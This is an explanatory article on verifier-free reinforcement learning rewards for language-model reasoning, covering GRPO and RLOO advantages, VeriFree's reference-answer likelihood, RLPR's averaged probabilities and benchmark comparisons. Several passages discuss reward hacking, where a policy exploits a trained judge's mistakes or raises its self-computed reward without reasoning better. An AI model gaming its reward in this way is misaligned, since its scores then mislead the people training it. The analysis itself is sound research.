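# Verifier-free rewards for reasoning: reference-answer likelihood, self-certainty and self-judging

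## Training a model to reason when no program can check the answer

Verifier-free reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving how large language models reason about questions whose answers no program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from a verifier, which here means anything outside the model that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a script that compares two numbers or a second language model that judges the answer. Verifier-free methods instead compute the reward from the model being trained. Some use the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer. Others use its confidence in what it wrote, the agreement among several of its attempts, or its written assessment of its own work. These methods are appealing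 partly because a model trained against a second model tends to learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The main question is whether verifier-free methods avoid this problem or replace it with others, chiefly a loss of accuracy during training and overconfident models.

### Samples, rewards and advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output. Researchers call the model, viewed as a distribution over whole outputs, the policy. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. Given a question $x$, the policy writes out its working as a reasoning trace $z$, then gives a final answer $y$.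 The dataset supplies a reference answer $y^*$. With a perfect verifier the reward is 1 if $y$ means the same as $y^*$, and 0 otherwise.

In one training step the program samples several outputs for the same question, gives each a reward $r$, and then adjusts the weights along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the weights to make this particular output more likely. The factor $r - b$, called the advantage, sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction. The baseline $b$ is roughly the reward one would have expected anyway. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, so long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, and can make the update much less noisy (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025,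 *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*).

Two ways of computing it dominate work on reasoning. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, takes the mean reward of the *other* samples as the baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this older estimator to language models. For $G$ samples with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ it reads

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

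GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, $\bar{r}$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose four samples earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO gives the correct sample an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1/3. Under GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct.

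GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards matters once rewards are fractions instead of zeros and ones. Rewards of 0.001, 0, 0 and 0 produce practically the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas the RLOO advantages shrink a thousandfold. A tiny difference in the probability the model assigns to an answer can therefore produce a full-sized update under GRPO and almost no update under RLOO. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division.

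Many training runs add a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ahmadian and colleagues fold it into the reward:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, y \mid x)}$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for an output that has become much more likely than it was under the frozen copy. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, because without it the text loses coherence.

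In reasoning work the penalty is often weak or absent. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, so an output 20,000 times as likely as under the reference policy loses only about 0.01 of reward. It also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty only limited drift since the last replacement. Zhou and colleagues used no penalty, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes many reasoning codebases that switch it off. That is reasonable when the reward is hard to cheat, but it seems riskier when the policy computes its own reward, because little else then slows a drift towards outputs that score well without being good.

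### From numbers to sentences

Verifier-free work departs from the recipe DeepSeek set out in early 2025. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step. One rule-based reward was for correct answers. Maths answers had to appear in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare them with the reference, and a compiler ran programs against test cases. A second rule-based reward, weighted equally, was for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

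The full R1 model also had to handle writing and open-ended requests. For these, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses that annotators had labeled safe or unsafe. It did not use such learned models for reasoning tasks, arguing that policies exploit them in large-scale training, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still describes training specialist models with GRPO and rewards specific to each domain, but it replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others.

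Rules work for numbers because a number can be written in only a few ways. If the reference is 8/5, a checker must also accept 1.6 and the typesetting code for the same fraction, and a modest set of rules will cover these forms. On mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule checkers accept are correct, and the checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of the correct answers. Outside mathematics, the first figure stays high but the second falls sharply. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule checkers on questions from many disciplines, and they accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers.

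*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of a rule checker rejecting correct answers. In the first, a chemistry question asks for the partial pressures in a mixture of ethanol and 1-propanol, and the reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The checker rejected the model's answer, a full sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol, although a chemist would mark it correct. It also rejected 4.9 newton-metres where the reference had 4.9 joules, which is the same quantity of work.

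Law is harder to check, because the answer may contain no number to extract. If the reference answer is "The promise is unenforceable for want of consideration", a correct reply might be "She cannot hold him to it, because she gave nothing in return", which shares almost no words with the reference. A wrong reply, "The promise is enforceable despite the want of consideration", shares most of them. Looser matching would therefore accept the wrong reply before the right one.

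Wrongly rejected answers can do less damage than their number suggests. Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The rule checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a small verifier model trained for the purpose accepted 78.7%. But when they trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each, it scored 58.1% with the rules and 60.1% with the verifier model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. A checker that rejects too much withholds reward from correct answers but seldom rewards wrong ones, and Gupta and Joshi find that errors of this sort slow learning and lower the final performance without pushing the model towards wrong answers. The questions in Ma and colleagues' experiment also came from a set they had filtered for short, verifiable answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a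 strong model-based verifier becomes much more important as answers get harder to verify, and string matching would be useless for a paragraph of legal argument.

### The usual substitute

Most researchers who work outside mathematics therefore use a trained judge, a separate model that scores answers or compares them with a reference. Ma and colleagues built one with 1.5 billion parameters. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's short answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with true or false. For tasks with no reference answer, such as ethical deliberation, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes judges that work through a rubric, a list of criteria, instead of giving one overall judgment.

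A policy can exploit a trained judge because the judge's mistakes follow patterns in the text. If the policy happens to produce a pattern that earns undeserved approval, it will be rewarded for repeating it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method also depends on already having a strong verifier model, which takes up memory and computation throughout training.

### Rewards from the policy itself

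The alternatives differ in where their information comes from, and the chemistry question can illustrate all of them.

VeriFree, a method from Zhou and colleagues, computes the reward from the reference answer. The policy writes only its reasoning trace. The training program then appends the reference answer, "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and measures the probability the policy assigns to those tokens. The probability is higher when the reasoning leads towards the right pressures. The policy never writes its own final answer, so no one has to decide whether its wording is equivalent to the reference. Rewards of this kind are called likelihood rewards.

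A confidence reward ignores the reference and looks at how concentrated the policy's probabilities were while it wrote. The standard measure of concentration is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, an even split among four has 2 bits, and a 99-to-1 split has about 0.08. Low entropy at each step of the partial-pressure calculation would earn a high reward.

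Agreement among samples is a cruder signal. The policy answers the question many times, and each attempt earns a reward if its answer matches the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call such methods ensemble-based and the confidence rewards certainty-based. They add that voting requires answers that a program can extract and compare, which many general tasks do not have.

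The policy can also grade its own work in writing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early industrial case that used voting over several of the model's own judgements to provide feedback on open-ended questions. Self-judging can still involve training with answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has the policy check its own outputs against a checklist, but trains it to do so partly with gold supervision.

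Now suppose the policy has learned a wrong method. A component's partial pressure is its mole fraction multiplied by its pure vapour pressure, but this policy usually multiplies the mole fraction by the total pressure. It gets 16.9 and 39.4 torr, which add up to the correct total of 56.3. It produces this error with high probability at each token and in nearly every sample, so its entropy is low and the samples agree. Asked to grade the answer, it may well repeat the mistake and approve. All three rewards can then be high for a wrong answer, but the likelihood reward will be close to zero, because the reference answer, "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", is very improbable after that working.

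A method is verifier-free if it uses no separate checker, and label-free if it uses no reference answers. VeriFree is verifier-free but not label-free, since it uses reference answers. The literature uses "verifier-free" loosely. Zhou and colleagues use it for a method that depends on reference answers, while *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) uses it for one that needs no labels. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, make a more useful distinction between intrinsic rewards, which need no ground truth, and rewards that use the likelihood of the ground-truth answer.

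Whether verifier-free methods escape exploitation depends a good deal on whether they use a reference answer. The policy did not produce the reference answer and cannot alter it, so the answer provides an independent check on confident errors. A label-free method derives the whole reward from the policy itself, so nothing in the training signal shows when the policy is confident but wrong. A reference answer gives only partial protection, however, because the policy that scores it changes with every update, and the reward could in principle rise for reasons other than better reasoning.

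Label-free methods attract interest despite their weakness partly because reference answers are expensive to produce. He et al. argue that human labels are too expensive to scale and will become harder to obtain as models match or surpass human experts in specialised fields. Reference answers are still more plentiful than verifiers. Kwiatkowski et al. observe that datasets of long-form questions include written answers even where responses can't be judged simply right or wrong. Early likelihood experiments made little use of these datasets. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), VeriFree and the closely related RLPR worked only with reference answers of about ten words or fewer.

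## Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward

VeriFree uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward, without taking its logarithm or averaging over tokens. Zhou and colleagues released the method in May 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They justify this reward by showing that, if only one string of text counts as correct, the probability equals the average reward a perfect checker would give.

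### One training step

The policy is prompted to reason step by step and then give its final answer inside a pair of tags. It samples eight responses of up to 3,000 tokens for each of 16 questions. The training program replaces the policy's answer in each response with the reference answer, then runs the policy once over the question, reasoning trace and reference answer together.

This single run, called a forward pass, yields the probability of every token given the tokens before it. The program multiplies together the probabilities of the $n$ tokens in the reference answer:

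$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

One training question asks which class of hazardous material carries a black-and-white label with a skull and crossbones, and the reference answer is "Class 6". If the policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Class" after its trace, and 0.8 to "6" after "Class", the reward for the trace is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

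Scoring this way takes little compute because the policy can score existing text in a single pass, while generating text takes one pass for each new token. A trained judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict has to generate that reasoning token by token. After scoring all 128 traces, the program uses them in one update of the weights.

### From a checked answer to a probability

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 if the policy's answer $y$ is the same string as $y^*$, and 0 otherwise. Write this reward as $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$. The policy first samples a trace and then an answer, so the expected reward is

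$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The sum weights the reward for each answer the policy could write by that answer's probability. Only the reference answer earns a reward, which is 1, so the sum equals that answer's probability. If the reference answer is "Class 6" and a trace leads the policy to write it 72% of the time, the checker would give 1 in 72% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.72, while VeriFree gives the trace 0.72 every time.

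The derivation requires that a single string be correct. If the reference is 8/5, and the policy would write "8/5" with probability 0.6 and "1.6" with probability 0.3, a perfect verifier would give the trace 0.9 on average and VeriFree would give it 0.6. The error always goes in this direction, because the correct strings together are at least as probable as any one of them. Gupta and Joshi accordingly read VeriFree as trading the false positives of a model-based verifier, which accepts some wrong answers, for the false negatives of exact matching. (Training with several accepted answers per question helped only slightly.)

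Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward seems harder to exploit, since the policy can no longer gain by writing wrong answers that a judge accepts. But the policy can become more likely to produce the reference answer without reasoning any better, as the gradient shows.

### The two terms of the gradient

The expected reward is a sum over traces of $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two terms. Using $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, they become

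$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes a trace more likely in proportion to its reward. The second term raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever trace the policy wrote. This is supervised learning on the reference answer, weighted by the reward. It can increase the reward even if the traces never change, because the policy can learn the answers to its training questions. Training with a checker has the same weakness, because its gradient contains a corresponding term for the sampled answer.

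Zhou and colleagues apply the RLOO baseline to the first term only. With $G$ traces per question, the update follows

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid x) + R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)\big]$$

Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 under four traces. The other three traces average 0.133, so the first has an advantage of 0.667. The two traces at 0.1 each get −0.267, and the last gets −0.133. The first term therefore makes the first trace more likely and the other three less likely.

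The answer term keeps the raw weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only for outputs the policy sampled, and the reference answer comes from the dataset. A baseline would make the answer's weight negative after a poor trace, which would train the policy to avoid the correct answer.

Without RLOO, the traces would also have weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Each update would then push up the probability of all four traces, only more strongly for the good one. When Zhou and colleagues removed the baseline from a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was lower throughout training and ended more than three points lower.

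The weight on the answer term probably also matters. Zhou and colleagues imagine a trace that arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Training the policy to write 6 after that trace would teach it to disregard its own reasoning. VeriFree does little of this because it weights the answer term by the answer's probability, and 6 is improbable after such a trace. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, give the answer term a weight of 1 however bad the trace is. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with JEPO on their general questions, the traces shrank until the model wrote almost nothing but the answer, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. LaTRO showed a similar trend. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fixed weight and noisy data were responsible. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight, though, because both methods also use a logarithm of the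 probability to reward the trace.

### Less noise from each trace

In the earlier example, the trace gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8. If the policy sampled an answer after this trace and a checker marked it, the reward would be 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Under VeriFree, the reward for this trace is always 0.8, so its variance is zero.

The random draw can harm training in a group of four traces. In 13% of cases, all four would produce wrong answers, and the question would supply no signal. In another 7%, the best trace would produce a wrong answer while at least one other produced a right one, so the best trace would have a negative advantage and training would make it less likely.

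Zhou and colleagues prove the general result for the whole gradient. Let $\hat{G}_{\text{check}}$ be the gradient estimate from one sampled trace and one sampled answer, and $\hat{G}_{\text{VF}}$ the VeriFree estimate from the trace alone. If one averages $\hat{G}_{\text{check}}$ over all the answers the policy might give after that trace, the result is exactly $\hat{G}_{\text{VF}}$. The law of total variance then gives

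$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{G}_{\text{check}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(\hat{G}_{\text{check}} \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z(\hat{G}_{\text{VF}})$$

The first term on the right is the noise from drawing an answer. It cannot be negative, so VeriFree's variance is never the larger of the two. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. Replacing an estimate with its average over one source of randomness keeps the expected value the same and removes the noise from that source.

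How much this reduces variance depends on the policy. If the four traces above were the only possible ones and equally likely, a sampled 0/1 reward would have a total variance of 0.21. Sampling the answer would account for 0.125 of that, and differences between the traces for the remaining 0.085. VeriFree would remove the 0.125. If the policy were almost certain what to answer after each trace, VeriFree would have little variance to remove. The noise from sampling traces remains in either case.

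The theorem assumes a unique answer string and a checker that requires an exact match, so it does not cover a judge that accepts paraphrases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats both conditions when it cites the theorem. The closest practical test of the derivation is in mathematics, where rule checkers work well and VeriFree should do about as well. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each reward on about 12,000 maths problems. VeriFree scored 84.6% on MATH-500, against 83.8% for rule checking, 50.2% against 50.1% on OlympiadBench, and 92.6% against 92.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

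### Where the trace meets the answer

Inserting the reference answer can change how the text just before it is tokenized, because the same characters can divide into tokens differently depending on their neighbours. If the program cuts the text after the opening tag `<answer>` and pastes in the reference answer, the tag's final `>` may combine with the characters after it into a different token from the one the policy sampled. The update would then train the policy on a sequence it did not write. Such data, called off-policy, can make training unstable.

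A special new token could mark the boundary unambiguously, but a base model, which has only been pretrained, would never have seen it, and Zhou and colleagues feared that it would harm performance. Instead, they moved the cut back by one character, so that the trace ends after the letter "r" and the closing bracket belongs to the inserted text. Standard vocabularies have no token in which a closing bracket follows an "r", so a token boundary always falls there.

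Common sampling software can also stop as soon as the policy has written the tag up to that letter, in which case the policy never has to write an answer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter run, a version that split the text at the complete tag was unstable and learned less well.

### The questions and the rival judge

The training questions come from the collection that Ma and colleagues built for their trained judge. They began with about 5 million instructions taken from websites, traced them to the original pages and kept those with answers written by people. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to select about a million questions with short, verifiable answers. They ran a second Gemini model eight times on each question and dropped those it always or never answered correctly. They also removed the easier mathematics questions, leaving about 230,000 questions in total.

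Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens, which would have excluded the partial-pressure answer "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". They also used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to discard poor-quality questions, leaving about 61,000. VeriFree trains without a verifier, but several models had already processed its data, including one that checked that the questions were answerable. Raw questions and answers from a law firm or a hospital would not be as clean. The method also does not apply to datasets without reference answers, such as coding tasks that supply only test cases.

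Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the two smaller models for about 4,000 steps and the largest for about 3,000. For comparison, they used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, to train the same models with rewards from Ma and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

The reward in that baseline combined the judge's verdict with penalties for format and length. A response in the wrong format earned −0.5, and a correct answer lost 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the reference, up to 0.5. A correct full sentence in place of "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" would therefore have lost half its reward, so the baseline also penalised some correct answers for their wording. If VeriFree does better than this baseline, the experiment cannot show whether the cause is lower variance, the judge's errors or these penalties.

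### Results against the judge

The main tests were three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions; SuperGPQA, with about 26,000 graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines; and GPQA-Diamond, with 198 difficult science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Model size | Training | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA-Diamond |
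|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None (base) | 33.3 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| 1.7B | Trained judge | 47.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| 1.7B | VeriFree | 46.9 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| 4B | None (base) | 47.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| 4B | Trained judge | 63.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 |
| 4B | VeriFree | 63.5 | 35.1 | 42.4 |
| 8B | None (base) | 59.8 | 31.0 | 38.9 |
| 8B | Trained judge | 65.9 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| 8B | VeriFree | 67.2 | 38.0 | 44.4 |

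At 8B, VeriFree leads by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.9 on SuperGPQA, the two large tests. Chance in the choice of questions would give these differences standard errors of roughly 0.6 and 0.4 points, so each lead is about twice its standard error. At 4B, the half-point lead on MMLU-Pro is within the noise, and the 0.8-point lead on SuperGPQA is borderline. The results at 1.7B are ties. These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, which Zhou and colleagues do not report.

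On GPQA-Diamond, the judge-trained models score higher than the VeriFree models at the two smaller sizes, but the test is too small to be strong evidence for either method. At 8B, VeriFree led by 44.4% to 43.9% in one set of evaluations and by 48.5% to 40.9% in another with nominally the same settings. Averaged over four attempts per question, VeriFree led by 1.4 points at 8B, and the judge-trained model led by half a point at 4B.

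VeriFree roughly matches the judge, with a slight edge at the largest size. This is still useful because the method needs no second model in memory and no verdicts during training. Zhou and colleagues also found VeriFree ahead of the judge throughout training at 8B, which they attribute to lower variance. They may be right, but the baseline's extra penalties could also be the cause.

They also compare VeriFree with Qwen's own finished models. The 8B VeriFree model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the 66.9% of Qwen3-8B in its "thinking" mode, which writes much longer traces. This result is less favorable to VeriFree than it looks, because the evaluation capped every response at 8,192 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the cap to 32,000 tokens lifted the thinking model from 36–38% to 59–62%. The VeriFree model did not benefit, scoring 46–48.5% under the lower cap and 44–47.4% under the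 higher one. VeriFree therefore did not produce a model equal to the best version of Qwen3-8B, but this is not a failure of the reward, since the thinking model had much more training, including on examples from stronger models.

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which is a weakness because Qwen models can improve under rewards that carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised an older Qwen maths model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Zhou and colleagues also tested one 3-billion-parameter model derived from Meta's Llama 3. VeriFree and the judge again produced nearly equal scores, 36.2% and 35.5% on MMLU-Pro.

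They also trained the 4B model on the questions from Ma and colleagues without the seven-token limit on reference answers, and it scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as before. Those answers are still short compared with a written explanation, and this reward fails on very long answers.

### Transfer to mathematics

In another run, Zhou and colleagues removed every maths question from the training data and trained the 8B model on the rest. The model improved on both the general tests and a suite of maths tests. They take this as evidence that VeriFree teaches reasoning skills that carry over between subjects.

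The result makes it unlikely that the policy only memorised answers, since it had seen no answers to maths questions. It is weaker evidence that the policy learned a general reasoning skill. The remaining questions included physics, chemistry and finance, which require a lot of calculation, so the policy may still have been trained on something close to mathematics. Zhou and colleagues also compared this model only with the untrained base model, and an untrained model can improve just by learning to finish its working and put an answer where the checker looks for it.

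The main runs did include mathematics, but their maths results are uneven. At 8B, VeriFree raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 41.3% to 50.2%, while the judge-trained model scored 41.8%. On Minerva Math, which also requires written answers, VeriFree lowered accuracy from 38.2% to 30.5%, while the judge-trained model scored 39.0%. The gap on Minerva narrowed when Zhou and colleagues averaged four attempts per question, with VeriFree at 34.7% and the judge-trained model at 36.5%.

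### What multiple-choice tests can support

Zhou and colleagues chose multiple-choice tests because a program can mark them easily. This also helps the comparison with the judge, because marking a letter leaves little room for a persuasive wrong answer, so neither method gains from having learned what a particular judge likes. If training with VeriFree had only made the policy more confident in short phrases, without improving its choices, its scores should not have risen as far above the base model's as they did.

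Part of that rise must come from models learning to give an answer in the required form, because some started below chance. The 1.7B base model scored 17.7% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The untrained Llama-based model scored 5.2% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten would usually give about 10%, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this low score to poor instruction-following. The comparison with the judge is therefore more informative than the comparison with the base model, and it shows much smaller differences.

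A list of options also changes the task. Zhou and colleagues show a trace from their trained model on a psychology question about why children obey rules. The model describes two stages of moral development, goes through all ten options, rejects most of them, compares two and picks the right one. The reasoning is competent, but much of it is elimination, which is possible only because the correct answer is listed. A doctor with a patient or a lawyer with a contract has no such list. The options also remove the difficulty that motivated verifier-free training, which is that a correct answer can take many forms.

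The gains also differ by subject. At 8B, VeriFree improved on the base model's MMLU-Pro score by about 10 points in mathematics and 11 in physics, but by 6 in law and 4 in both health and psychology. The scores for law and philosophy suggest that the benefit extends beyond calculation, though accuracy in law was still only 37.3%. This pattern fits separate evidence, cited by Yang and colleagues, that traces learned from verifiable rewards help much less with general question answering than with verifiable problems.

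The experiments therefore support only the claim that training on short reference answers improves a model's ability to choose the right option across many academic subjects, about as well as training with a small judge does. Finding out whether the same model would also write better answers of its own requires tests with free-form answers, like those *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later included.

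## Averaged token probabilities and answers worded differently from the reference

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the reference answer, so one improbable word can ruin the score of an otherwise good trace. In June 2025, a month after VeriFree appeared, Yu and colleagues released RLPR, which takes the mean of the same probabilities instead:

$$r(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

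Their example compares two traces, one with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives rewards of 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while averaging them gives 0.537 and 0.550. Taking the cube root of each product to correct for length still leaves a large gap, 0.18 against 0.32. The difference between 0.01 and 0.05 may only reflect how strongly the policy expected a synonym. If so, the two traces are about equally good and the mean is the better score.

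Choosing between the product and the mean also affects which trace ranks higher. Suppose a third trace gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9. Its product is higher than the first trace's (0.009 against 0.0063), but its mean is much lower (0.383 against 0.537). The product ranks these two traces correctly if the first token carries the substance of the answer, while the mean ranks them correctly if the first token is "The".

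### Tokens that are easy once the answer has begun

The policy scores each token of the reference answer given the tokens before it, so some tokens are easy to predict whatever the trace contained. For example, the reference "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" has five tokens if each number, unit and comma counts as one. After a sound trace, their probabilities might be 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.92. After a trace that used the wrong method, they might be 0.02, 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95. The mean is still 0.64, but the product is below 0.01.

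Most of that 0.64 is harmless because the units and the comma add the same amount to every trace's score, and the group baseline subtracts it. The 0.4 for "26.3" is more of a problem. A policy that has computed the total pressure of 56.3 torr can subtract the 30.0 that comes before "26.3" and predict the second number without having found either one. Taking the product of the token probabilities limits this kind of credit because the first number's low probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

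The correctness of a long answer may also depend on a single word. If the reference is "The promise is unenforceable for want of consideration", a trace that reaches the opposite conclusion may mainly lower the probability of "unenforceable". If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the mean over the eight words falls by 0.1. The mean could fall just as much after a correct trace if the policy is more likely to begin its answer with "She" than "The". The product of the probabilities doesn't distinguish these cases either, since each drop divides it by nine.

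Yang and colleagues' Direct Reasoning Optimization weights each reference token by how much its probability varies between traces. This should remove most of the influence of "torr", whose probability hardly varies. It would not obviously help with "The", because the policy's most likely opening can vary between traces as much as its conclusion does.

The informative tokens can still stand out. Yu and colleagues give an example in which a response to an ordering question wrongly put option A before option B, and the probability dropped at the reference token where the response had the order wrong.

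RLPR also differs from VeriFree in that its update makes the whole response more or less likely, including the answer the policy wrote. The program swaps in the reference answer only to compute the score. Because the score depends only on the trace, a good and a bad answer after the same trace receive the same reward, and the updates to the answer tokens average out to zero.

RLPR has no equivalent of VeriFree's second gradient term, which trains the policy directly on the reference answer. This removes the most direct way for the policy to increase its reward without reasoning better. The policy can still learn to write traces that make the dataset's usual phrasing more likely, for example by ending with the bare result in the expected form.

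### Subtracting the score without reasoning

Some reference answers are easy to guess from the question alone, so a high probability after the trace may say little about the trace. RLPR therefore computes a second score, $r_0$, by the same formula but with no reasoning between question and answer. The reward is the improvement, clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{r}(z) = \mathrm{clip}\big(r(z) - r_0,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

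Yu and colleagues call this debiasing. But they train with GRPO, where the subtraction alone doesn't change the advantages. The value of $r_0$ is the same for every trace of a question, so subtracting it lowers each reward and the group mean equally and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. They note that dividing by the answer's length is redundant under GRPO, which is true for a similar reason, but they don't apply the point to $r_0$.

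Any effect must therefore come from clipping at the lower limit, because $r - r_0$ can never exceed 1. Suppose four traces score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and $r_0$ is 0.55. The clipped rewards are 0.35, 0.05, 0 and 0. Clipping changes the GRPO advantages from 1.50, 0.12, −0.35 and −1.27 to 1.71, −0.34, −0.69 and −0.69.

The clipping thus treats the two unhelpful traces alike, and it makes the second trace less likely even though that trace improved on answering directly. If every trace scores below $r_0$, all the rewards are zero and the question gives no training signal. This isn't obviously desirable, since the policy might have a lot to learn from a question on which reasoning makes the correct answer less probable.

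Removing the debiasing step lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, which tests applying theorems to science problems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva Math. Yu and colleagues attribute the step's benefit to the removal of bias due to the question and the reference answer. Given the cancellation, the clipping is a likelier cause. The drops could also be due to chance, because a score near 55% on TheoremQA's 747 text-only questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

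### Dropping questions whose rewards barely differ

With 0/1 rewards, a question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong gives no training signal, because every answer gets the same reward. Averaged token probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so such a question still gives a signal, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales its tiny reward differences up to full-sized updates.

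RLPR filters out such questions by discarding any question whose rewards have a standard deviation below a cutoff. The cutoff follows a moving average of the standard deviations from recent steps, because a fixed cutoff would be too strict at one stage of training and too loose at another. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.5 times this average for Qwen, 0.9 times for Llama and the full average for Gemma.

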